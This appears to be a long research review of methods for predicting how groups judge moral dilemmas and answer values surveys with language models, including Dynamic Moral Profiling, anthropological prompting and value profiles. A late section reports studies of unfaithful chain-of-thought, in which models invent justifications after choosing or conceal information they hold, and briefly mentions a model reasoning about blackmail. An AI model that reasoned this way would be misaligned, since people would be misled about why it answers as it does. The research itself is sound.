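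### A survey of 613 Americans

A list that GPT-4 wrote might fit some groups' views better than others'. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States and made an effort to include marginalized groups. The participants said whether they agreed with 683 items across 100 situations and whether a perspective was missing. They agreed with 81% of the items on average. Rates were similar across the larger groups, at 82.6% for liberals and 80.0% for conservatives, and 81.7% for Black participants and 80.5% for White participants. Two of 32 statistical tests for differences between groups were significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce, and neither was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

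This does not show that the list is representative, even of Americans, because the groups may have been too small to reveal differences. The published breakdown covers 468 people, including 34 Hispanic participants, three Hindus and two Muslims. Hispanic participants agreed with 76.8% of the items, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 91%. The 35 bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight participants. With so few people and so many comparisons, this gap could be a coincidence or could reflect a real omission from the list.

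Averages can also hide opposing differences, since liberals and conservatives could each accept 81% of the list while rejecting different parts of it. For sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only seven of 17 conservatives agreed with an item about the duty to protect life. For giving people things for free, eight of nine conservatives but only four of 16 liberals agreed that this may undermine personal responsibility. Sorensen and colleagues chose these items because their gaps were among the largest, so chance probably makes the gaps look larger than they are.

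The participants' comments did not always fit the format either. Some participants wrote that they had another perspective but did not describe it, and others gave general advice such as "do what is correct".

Most importantly for prediction, the survey measured whether people agreed with an item, not how much it mattered to them. Two people can both accept that honesty counts against the lie and that the friend's well-being counts in favor, and still reach opposite verdicts. All participants lived in the United States, so the survey doesn't show whether people elsewhere would agree.

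### Where a group's weights could come from

Kaleido would give the same list for a care home in Aldmoor as for one in Brackwater. To predict Aldmoor's judgment, a user would have to give a high weight to the duty to care for one's parents. For Brackwater, the user would also have to add the belief that local homes are understaffed to the description of the situation.

One could try to estimate weights by finding those that best reproduce a group's past verdicts. But ValuePrism has about 21,600 differently worded values, rights and duties, too many to weight one at a time, so similar items would have to share a weight.

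In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group values, rights and duties in two ways. One method clusters items with similar explanations. The other uses GPT-4o-mini to assign items to Schwartz's ten values, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with 95% of the assignments. They then train a model to predict an item's valence from the situation and the item's group, with a penalty when the average prediction for a group differs from the group's average label. Across several datasets, this predicted labels better than methods that ignore values.

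For ValuePrism, however, the groups consist of GPT-4's explanations rather than people. The clustering version also assigns each test item to a group using the explanation that GPT-4 wrote alongside the answer. Its success means that a reason helps to predict the valence that goes with it. ValuePrism has no communities, so it can't be used to test whether a community's values help to predict that community's judgments. The value-profile study by Sorensen and colleagues also uses ValuePrism as one of its datasets.

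In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank values for other situations. Their dataset of more than 6,000 questions, Re³Culture, does not build on ValuePrism, but it contains the kind of information that Kaleido's formula needs. Participants chose questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get different answers elsewhere. For each question, they selected the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing, ranked them by importance and wrote an answer. They did this separately for their own perspective and for what they took to be their community's.

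Some of the answers resemble the two towns. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore prioritized accurate and verifiable information, while the one from China prioritized preventing social harm and keeping public order.

Yao and colleagues found that a general values questionnaire is little help in choosing how to weight values for an individual. They used each participant's scores on Schwartz's ten values to predict which of two values the participant would rank higher in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the values people selected into Schwartz's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the figure. Averages for whole groups may be more reliable than individual scores.

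Priorities also changed with the topic. Across the four countries, participants put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153 on a scale of relative emphasis). On personal life choices, they put self-direction far ahead of conformity (0.361 to 0.115). A single weight for conformity would therefore misrepresent these participants on at least one of the topics.

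The rankings carry information about the answers. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the values participants had ranked, and this fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. But participants had written their answers with the rankings in mind, so some consistency was built in, and the check did not involve predicting answers to new questions. Rankings were most alike among people from the same country answering questions on the same topic, which is more encouraging for prediction. Weights collected on some family questions may therefore be reusable for other family questions in the same country, though probably not for questions about work or politics.

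## Sampling the values people cite in moral dilemmas

Kaleido lists the values that bear on a situation but doesn't show how much a particular group cares about each. One way to estimate this is to count how often the group's members cite each value when they explain their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026; first preprint July 2025), Russo, Nozza and colleagues did this for a large online forum and used the counts to condition language models.

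### The dilemmas and the people who judged them

The forum is r/AmItheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a parent of two has declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters reply with a standard verdict and usually give their reasons. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies. They kept the two most common verdicts, "not the asshole" and "you're the asshole", and treated them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

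Models may have seen such posts in training, and they tend to side with whoever is telling the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral summary. They asked it three times whether the summary still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. In a check with 100 people, readers of the summaries mostly agreed with readers of the originals about the basic facts. But the commenters judged the full posts, and the summaries given to the models may omit details that swayed them.

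The commenters are not representative of any country's population. In August 2019, more than 15,000 of the forum's users answered a survey for VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides*. About 68% lived in North America, over 80% were white, 77% were 18 to 34 years old, 63% were women and most leaned left. Roughly half had never posted or commented, so the survey describes the forum's readers better than its commenters. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) reported similar results in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*. Of 105,376 users who had given their age and gender in a post, 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998.

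Commenters can also read one another's verdicts, so the 32 verdicts on a post are probably not independent. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed 2,159 people dilemmas from the forum and asked for a verdict before and after an intervention. Among those who saw how the forum's users had split, 15.9% of judgments changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group.

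### From written reasons to 60 values

Russo and colleagues identified the values in each comment with a version of Kaleido that outputs only values, not rights or duties. It produced 3,783 different expressions from the reasons given by people and models. Many were too specific to be useful, such as "emotional well-being of Michael".

The researchers grouped the expressions by meaning into 73 clusters. These were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means clearly distinct clusters. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters and moved expressions that did not fit, and five student research assistants revised the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values, which include autonomy, honesty, loyalty, privacy and punctuality.

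Some of the categories overlap, such as "welfare" and "well-being", or "care", "nurturing" and "compassion". Without duties, an objection like Aldmoor's would have to go under "family" or "responsibility". Kaleido learned to list values for short descriptions of situations, so it may attribute values to a commenter that they did not have in mind.

### Where models and people diverge

Russo and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each dilemma and give reasons. Each model answered as many times as there were human judgments. The error for a dilemma is the difference between the percentage of people and the percentage of model answers that call the behavior acceptable. If 24 of 32 commenters say "acceptable" (75%) and 20 of 32 model answers say the same (62.5%), the error is 12.5 percentage points.

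The models did well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, and did worse as opinion became more divided. The average error was about 25 points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. A "council" that pooled answers from all the models had the lowest error, at 22 points. But on the most divided dilemmas, the council's error was about 31 points, because models often gave nearly the same verdict every time.

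The models in this study are now old, but newer work finds the same pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 everyday scenarios with two possible actions. Where people split evenly, a model's repeated answers still favored the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Even some frontier models went against a strong human consensus in 15% to 20% of cases.

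Models also cited a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, whereas people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appear in both top tens, so the difference is mostly in how often each value was mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions but 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because 32 strangers bring more varied experience to a question than one model answering 32 times.

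Machidon and colleagues found a similar difference without using Kaleido. Their annotators and models picked reasons from a fixed list of ten moral principles. Three frontier models matched the human majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of questions. But for everyday actions, the principles chosen by different models overlapped much more (0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those chosen by different people (0.42). The overlap between people and models was only 0.35.

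### How Dynamic Moral Profiling works

Dynamic Moral Profiling (DMP) gives the model a different set of priorities each time it answers. It has four steps:

1. Count how often people cite each of the 60 values, first across the whole dataset and then by topic.
2. For each answer the model will give, draw a value profile at random from the topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
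3. Put the profile in the prompt, and tell the model to base its judgment entirely on these priorities.
4. Pool the verdicts to get the predicted share of people who find the behavior acceptable.

The topic's distribution is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, where each draw is a set of shares that add up to 100%. Suppose there were only three values, and commenters across the forum cited autonomy 50% of the time, family 30% and honesty 20%. For disputes about money, one draw might give 42%, 41% and 17%, and another 58%, 24% and 18%. Over many draws, the shares average 50%, 30% and 20%.

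A number called α controls how much the draws differ from these averages. Russo and colleagues used 10, so in the example the share for autonomy would typically differ from 50% by about 15 points. The difference would be about 35 points if α were 1 and 7 points if it were 50.

In the case of the brother's tuition, a profile dominated by autonomy will probably lead the model to accept the refusal, while one dominated by family could lead it to condemn the refusal or to excuse it for the children's sake. The profile records which values people cite but not which verdict they use them to support, so the model has to work out whether each value counts for or against the refusal.

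Drawing values from a tally also loses information about which ones people cite together. A profile can combine tradition and individualism even if hardly anyone cites both. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by basing each persona on a real survey respondent.

DMP reduced the average error from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The models' ten most-cited values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, but this drop is weak evidence of better reasoning because the prompt supplied the values. As Russo and colleagues acknowledge, a model could keep its original verdict and justify it with the values it was given.

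### Where the profiles came from

Russo and colleagues counted values across all the comments in the dataset, including those on the dilemmas they were making predictions about. This probably inflated the results little, if at all, because a typical dilemma supplies 32 of the 51,776 comments and the profiles do not include verdicts.

The choice of α is a bigger concern, because the researchers tried five settings on the same dilemmas and reported the best one as their main result. The average error was 18.2 points with α at 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50. All five had a lower error than the council, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on a setting they chose using the human verdicts.

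The researchers also tested DMP on another 300 dilemmas that they had not used to build the list of values, which gives a better estimate of how the method performs on new questions. DMP's error was 11 points, compared with 24 for the council. These dilemmas came from the same forum, so the test does not show that value counts from one group help to predict another group's judgments. The researchers don't say whether they took the value counts for this test from the old comments or the new ones.

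### The demographic baselines

Russo and colleagues compared DMP with two forms of demographic conditioning. In one, the prompt included an age and gender drawn from those that commenters had disclosed. In the other, it included scores for age, gender and political leaning, which the researchers had inferred from the other forums where each commenter was active. The average errors were 29 and 27 points respectively, no better than GPT-4o-mini's 25 points without a persona.

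DMP's 8 points is a large improvement on both, but these labels were weak baselines. According to Hou and colleagues, commenters who shared the poster's gender were only 3.2 points more likely to side with the poster, and closeness in age mattered even less. The personas did not include country or religion, which predict many opinions better. Russo and colleagues do not name the models that ran DMP and the personas, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. They report no demographic baseline for the 300 new dilemmas.

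### More varied answers or better reasons

Since a model that repeats one verdict does badly whenever people disagree, anything that varies its answers could improve the score, whether or not it captures people's reasons. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, which makes it possible to calculate how some very simple forecasts would do. The first three rows below assume that dilemmas are spread evenly within each level:

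| Forecast | Average error, most divided dilemmas | Average error, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% "acceptable" | 5 points | 25 points |
| 100% for the majority's verdict | 45 points | 25 points |
| 75% for the majority's verdict | 20 points | 12.5 points |
| Model council | 31 points | 22 points |
| DMP | 5 points | 8 points |

On the most divided dilemmas, DMP did no better than a forecast of 50% every time. Across all dilemmas it did much better than that forecast, which would miss by 25 points on average. But a forecaster who knew only which side had the majority, and always gave that side 75%, would cut the error to 12.5 points without considering anyone's values. This comparison favors the forecaster, since models do not always know which side has the majority, but it shows how much of DMP's improvement could come from less one-sided answers.

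The 5-point error is also lower than expected if each prediction pools about 32 separate answers. When opinion is evenly split, chance alone would make even a model with exactly the right probability of answering "acceptable" miss by about 7 points on average. Russo and colleagues may have pooled several runs, or averaged across dilemmas before calculating the error, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel.

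Their own results show that randomness helps. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1, the error fell by 3 to 12 points for every model and for the council. Abels and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature worsened survey predictions with every prompting method they tried. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), raising the temperature brought models' answers closer to the spread of human choices in an operations management experiment.

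The effect of α suggests the same thing. Changing α more than halved the error, but it would hardly have mattered if the researchers had combined α with each topic's comments in the standard way. Even with 50 topics, each would have about 1,000 comments, which would far outweigh an α of 10 or 50. Perhaps α mainly affected how much the profiles varied, and 10 happened to give about the right spread.

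The best evidence that the content of the profiles matters comes from another baseline, for which Russo and colleagues drew profiles in the same way from the six concerns of a version of moral foundations theory that includes liberty. These profiles did not improve on the existing baselines, so random profiles are not enough by themselves. However, the DMP profiles were also far more varied, because there are 34,220 ways to choose three values from 60 and only 20 ways to choose three concerns from six.

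DMP could plausibly work as intended. All dilemmas on a topic share the same distribution of values, so the profiles contain no information about which dilemmas divided people. But the model should give the same verdict under any profile when nearly every value supports it, and vary its verdict with the profile when the values conflict. However, irrelevant changes to a prompt would also alter more verdicts in close cases than in clear ones.

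Testing profiles drawn with equal probability from all 60 values, or borrowed from an unrelated topic, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If these profiles worked as well as the real ones, the frequencies with which people cite each value would not be improving the results. Russo and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with a fixed 50% forecast. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, includes a similar baseline, which gives every answer option the same probability.

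The baselines also lack a direct forecast. Every prompt asked the model for its own verdict or a persona's, not for the share of commenters who would find the behavior acceptable. Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison of prompts suggests that part of the 22-point error may reflect what the models were asked rather than a lack of knowledge about the forum.

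## Anthropological prompting and reasoning about culture

Anthropological prompting gives a model a demographic persona and has it reason about how culture, background and experience might affect that person's answer. Unlike Dynamic Moral Profiling, it does not give the model values that people have cited. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, where it improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Egyptians' survey answers by a few points, but it is unclear whether the anthropology caused the improvement.

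### Seven considerations and a persona

The method takes its inspiration from ethnographic fieldwork, in which anthropologists spend long periods with the people they study. The prompt begins with seven considerations:

1. Emic and etic perspectives: insiders and outsiders think about a question in different ways.
2. Cultural context: answers depend on where people come from, where they live, what language they speak and who their kin are.
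3. Individual values and personal experience: both shape how people understand daily life.
4. Socioeconomic background: income, family wealth and class affect answers.
5. Cultural relativism: no culture is better than another.
6. Space and time: age and place matter.
7. Nuance: people respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

The prompt then describes a persona by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One persona is a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who completed higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The model must answer from his perspective and convince later readers that the answer is his. The prompt ends with an instruction to write one paragraph of reasoning based on the seven considerations and then choose an option.

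The considerations are the same for every persona and contain no facts about Egypt. The third mentions only that values matter, so the model has to guess the man's values from his six attributes. For a 46-year-old man from Aldmoor or Brackwater, it would have to guess whether he objects to care homes out of duty or because he expects neglect.

### The Egyptian and American respondents

The seventh round of the World Values Survey included 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 303 from each country so that every Egyptian had an American counterpart of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They chose 30 questions on topics such as trust, security, migration, religion and politics.

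The researchers did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they used ChatGPT to write four versions of each question from a short description. Some versions were garbled. One asks whether neighbors of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood", apparently because "not mentioned" is one of the survey's answer codes.

They also excluded every case in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. This focuses the test on differences between the countries and makes it harder. With an ordinary persona prompt in English, GPT-3.5 matched 23.4% of the Egyptians' remaining answers, compared with 30.2% before the exclusion.

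AlKhamissi and colleagues used two scores. The hard score is the share of answers that match exactly. The soft score gives partial credit when the options form a scale:

soft credit = 1 − |predicted option − actual option| / (number of options − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from "very much" to "not at all". If the respondent chose the third and the model predicts the second, the prediction is one step off and scores 1 − 1/3, or two thirds, compared with zero on the hard score. If the respondent chose one end of the scale and the model predicts the other, the prediction gets zero on both scores. If the options have no order, or the respondent answered "don't know", only an exact match earns credit.

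These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the Egyptian survey, with prompts in English:

| Prompt | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 0.483 | 0.244 |
| Persona, seven considerations and written reasoning | 0.510 | 0.284 |

The comparison seems to favor the ordinary prompt, whose answer was a majority vote over five samples, while anthropological prompting used only one sample. Still, both scores are low. On a four-point scale, a random guess earns an average hard score of 0.25 and an average soft score between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on the true answer. This is only a rough baseline because not all 30 questions have four options, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 was close to guessing with either prompt.

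Translating an ordinary persona prompt into Arabic helped about as much as anthropological prompting. Without reasoning or anthropological framing, the Arabic prompt scored 0.502 (soft) and 0.286 (hard), averaged over the four wordings. The ordinary English prompt scored 0.660 and 0.402 for the American respondents, so anthropological prompting closed only a small part of the gap between the two countries.

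AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that the method made accuracy more equal across social classes and education levels. The ordinary prompt had been more accurate for people with more education and higher status. But only seven of the 303 personas had the lowest level of education, and only 25 were lower class, so the evidence for these groups is limited.

### Reasoning and framework together

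The anthropological prompt adds a framework and a paragraph of reasoning to the persona. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for reasoning without the framework, so their result cannot show which addition helped.

In other studies, reasoning without a framework has usually helped little. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference between direct answers and step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the output of two reasoning models did not consistently bring their answers closer to those of population subgroups, and sometimes moved them further away. In Zhu and colleagues' study, requiring reasoning slightly lowered accuracy until training rewarded correct answers. These findings suggest that the framework might explain the Egyptian result.

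But reasoning can also move a model's answers in a particular direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers from several models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Reasoning shifted the models' values toward self-enhancement and toward conservation, Schwartz's term for tradition, conformity and security. It also made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical context in the prompt.

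A shift toward tradition could bring the model's answers closer to those of Egyptian respondents, regardless of what the model wrote about the persona. Testing the prompt on the American respondents would help check this, because the same shift should make those predictions worse. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues report the anthropological prompt's results only for Egypt.

One old model, one country and 30 questions are also a small basis for a general claim. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and Casper (2025) question the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and show that narrow experiments can give a misleadingly incomplete picture of a model's cultural alignment.

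### The prompt as a later baseline

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the anthropological prompt as a baseline for their own training method. They tested it on two kinds of task. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B had to detect content such as hate speech, threats and spam in five languages. In the second, Qwen-2.5-7B had to judge whether statements about five countries' customs were true, using questions from CulturalBench. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

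The prompt raised the score on seven of the ten detection tasks. The largest gain was on offensive language in Arabic, from 38.7 to 76.2. But the score on gender bias in Chinese fell from 16.7 to 0, meaning the model correctly identified none of the biased sentences. CulturalBench scores fell for four of the five countries (from 47.8 to 27.8 for Turkey) and rose slightly for South Korea. When the researchers repeated four detection tasks with a 70-billion-parameter model, the prompt helped on two, made little difference on a third and reduced the score for threats in Bengali from 30.7 to 0.

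Some of the gains probably have little to do with culture. The prompt improved spam detection in both Chinese and Turkish, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that spam is less related to culture than the other content. A long preamble may have just made the model more likely to flag content.

This was also not a fair test of the original method. Every persona was a married, upper-middle-class man of 50 with higher education, and only his nationality changed. The detection tasks also told the model to give no explanation or reasoning, which contradicts the anthropological prompt's request for a paragraph. The results show that the prompt is not a reliable general aid, but they show little about how well it predicts the answers of varied respondents.

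### Guessed norms and supplied values

Other studies come closer to testing whether a model can work out a group's values for itself. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had reasoning models write down the norms of each of 18 countries and then use them to answer World Values Survey questions. In one version, the model wrote the norms from a topic alone, such as religious values. In another, it also saw the country's most common answers to five questions on the topic. The test used the remaining questions, which covered the same countries and topics.

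The score is 100 when a model gives the country's most common answer to every question, and it falls as the answers move away:

| Added to a persona from the country | 7B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Norms written from the topic alone | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Survey answers as examples | 60.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Norms written from survey answers | 61.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

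Norms written from the topic alone are the closest equivalent to anthropological prompting, because the model relies on what it already associates with the country. These norms added less than one point. Norms based on survey answers added up to 2.7 points and worked better than showing the model survey answers directly. Putting the answers into words therefore seems to have helped, but most of the gain over the persona required real information about the country.

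Norms based on survey answers also helped a model that does not reason at length before answering. Given these norms, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score rose from 66.6 to 68.9, slightly ahead of the 14B reasoning model's. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the reasoning model gained more, but it also started lower.

One example shows how a model can reason from the wrong values. When asked to answer as an American about having drug addicts as neighbors, the untrained model reasoned from empathy and chose the answer that welcomed them, but most Americans in the survey gave the other answer. After training on reasoning that included American norms, the model mentioned health, safety and community well-being and chose the majority's answer.

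Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, separated the effect of a country label from that of a value. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors, and the model must advise on how to give feedback. According to the description behind this scenario, people in Thailand generally avoid direct criticism. The prompt could include the country, a relevant value (here, that avoiding offense to others is important), the norm itself, or a combination.

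They ran the value conditions on the 3,495 scenarios that had a value attached. Two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm, and their labels agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of advice that fitted:

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 62.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
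| Value | 64.3% | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| Country and value | 75.9% | 77.8% | 88.8% |

Supplying a value along with the country raised scores by 8 to 13 points over supplying the country alone. This is direct evidence that adding values to a label can improve predictions in unfamiliar situations, but the test made this easy because a language model had chosen each value to fit the norm, which gave away part of the answer. A forecaster who did not already know the Thai custom would have to work out that avoiding offense mattered more than, say, honesty. The documented norm is also a general description of a country and doesn't measure how many of its people agree with it.

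The difference between people's own values and those they attribute to their community affects any method that relies on a model's own ideas about a culture. In Yao and colleagues' Re³Culture study, models playing community members were closer to the values participants attributed to their community than to the participants' own values in nearly all the cultures tested. The models also varied less across demographic profiles than real people did. The World Values Survey mostly covers respondents' own views, so a model that reasons its way to a culture's best-known norms may miss how far people privately depart from them.

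### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

In anthropological prompting, a model may settle on an option first and then write a paragraph justifying it, even though the paragraph reads like an account of how the model reached its choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and calls the option the pre-committed answer.

A correct forecast for one survey question is still correct if the model invented its justification, but the invented justification becomes a problem when the situation changes. If the town's name led a model to forecast "wrong" for a man in Brackwater, and the model added the fear of neglect afterward as a justification, it may not revise the forecast when it learns that the home is excellent.

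Studies of moral dilemmas find that models' reasons and choices usually go together. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models and classified the reasoning using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The association between reasoning and choice was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often used high-stage reasoning to justify choices more typical of lower stages.

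The type of reasoning also hardly depended on the dilemma. The models appealed to the two highest stages in 86% of responses, and asking them to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Because the reasons vary so little between dilemmas, they cannot explain much about why a model's choices differ.

Whether a model reasons before or after choosing may matter. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), how often models saved the larger group was more closely related to the reasons they gave before deciding than to those they gave afterward. Anthropological prompting also puts the reasoning first. But this correlation does not prove that the reasons caused the choice, since a model could tailor its reasons to a choice it already favors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found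 signs of this in frontier models on general questions. Some models changed the facts they cited between two variants of a question, in ways that supported a biased answer.

Reasoning about values does not guarantee that a model's answer will reflect them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested models on 4,941 dilemmas in which a person seeks advice. The models first rated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage, then gave advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Another model identified the values in the advice, and the researchers measured how well these matched the ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3.

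Reasoning lowered the match for three of four models, for example from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, and raised it from 0.477 to 0.498 for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation while reasoning but left them out of its advice. A lower match does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, since the reasoning may have given the model grounds to depart from its initial ratings. But values that appear only in the reasoning are a poor guide to what the model will recommend.

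Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, checked whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the most common answers of American demographic groups in OpinionQA. The model reached 67.7% accuracy when trained to answer directly, 65.8% when trained to imitate another model's reasoning, and 72.3% when trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

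The researchers then showed the reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without naming the group. Claude picked the same answer as the trained model in 94.6% of cases for the imitated reasoning, but in only 70.3% for reinforcement learning, the most accurate method. The researchers read some of the mismatched reasoning from reinforcement learning on ValuePrism and found that it often presented both sides without a clear conclusion. A justification invented after the fact would easily pass this check, which limits it as a measure of faithfulness.

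None of these scores measures the quality of the reasoning. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, argue that experts can recognize a well-supported interpretation without agreeing with it. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen that compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader may take this as a hint of her approaching death and another as gentle comedy, and both can support their reading from the text. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts check for factual errors, rate how well the evidence supports an interpretation, and separately rate how plausible it is. Similarly, an anthropologist could approve of a paragraph about the man from Fayoum even if its conclusion differed from his answer, or reject one that reached his answer through a stereotype.

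Researchers have to change the reasoning to find out whether it causes an answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did this with AI agents choosing their next action. Inserting a sentence that supported the agent's preferred action raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. The inserted sentences had less influence once the agent strongly preferred an action.

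Handwritten edits to a model's reasoning may understate how much that reasoning affects its behavior. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that such edits had little effect when the model was reasoning about blackmail or whistleblowing, partly because it ignored or overwrote sentences that did not fit. When the model generated the alternative reasoning itself, some changes eliminated the behavior.

Arif and colleagues provide the closest evidence on culture, although they intervened on the prompt and the model's internal processing instead of its written reasoning. They gave models a false norm, for example that people in Thailand generally criticize others directly. The share of advice that fitted the true norm fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the models had no cultural information. Llama presented its advice as the named country's custom in 97% of its answers.

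The models still had the correct information. When the prompt stated a false norm, Llama kept to the true one only 25.5% of the time on questions it could answer from the country alone. Blocking the model from using the false statement while it wrote raised this to 88.9%. The models' internal state just before the first word of the answer also helped predict whether they would resist the false norm. Predictions from this state ranked a case in which the model resisted above one in which it did not 79% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the outcome was therefore settled before the model wrote anything, and its explanation in terms of local custom hid the fact that it had information to the contrary.

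These results suggest a way to test anthropological prompting. A researcher could keep an Egyptian persona but replace the paragraph about that persona with the one the model wrote for the matched American, then check whether the answer changes. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored only the final answers.

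## Value profiles inferred from a person's ratings

Anthropological prompting has a model guess a person's values from a few demographic attributes. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, first published in March 2025, Sorensen and colleagues instead use judgments the person has already made, such as survey answers or decisions about which comments are toxic. One language model summarizes these ratings in a value profile, and another uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. On most of the datasets they tested, profiles predicted much better than demographics but somewhat worse than the past ratings themselves.

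### The encoder and the decoder

The first model, called the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and lists values or beliefs that could explain them. Sorensen and colleagues instructed it to list general beliefs that would apply in other situations, and told it that "it is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". They tried three Google models as encoders: the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not train any of them, partly to keep the profiles readable. An encoder trained to help the decoder might have produced wording that predicts well but means little to people.

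The smallest encoder wrote one typical profile from a person's answers to an American opinion survey. It lists support for more government services, a preference for diplomacy over military strength, concern about inequality and a positive view of same-sex marriage. Some of these are values in Schwartz's sense, but others are opinions on particular issues. Another profile lists support for free tuition at public colleges, which is little more than a restated survey answer.

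The instructions call for beliefs as well as values, so a profile could record that someone in Brackwater expects care homes to neglect their residents, but only if the person's ratings show it.

The second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible answer. It is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which Sorensen and colleagues trained and tested as follows:

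1. Assign half of the raters to training and half to testing, at random.
2. Divide each rater's ratings at random into two parts. The encoder writes a profile from the first part.
3. Train the decoder to predict the second part for the training raters.
4. Test it on the second part for the test raters, whose ratings played no role in training.

They trained other decoders in the same way but replaced the profile with the rater's demographics, up to 32 ratings from the first part as demonstrations, or nothing. They repeated the main comparisons with five random splits of the raters.

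### Usable information

Sorensen and colleagues compare these kinds of information by how much each one lowers the log loss on held-out ratings, and call this reduction usable information. The decoder that knows nothing about the rater has still learned how people in general answer, so a profile earns no credit for describing what everyone has in common. Here is an invented example:

| Information about the rater | Log loss | Usable information |
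|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Demographics | 0.95 | 0.05 |
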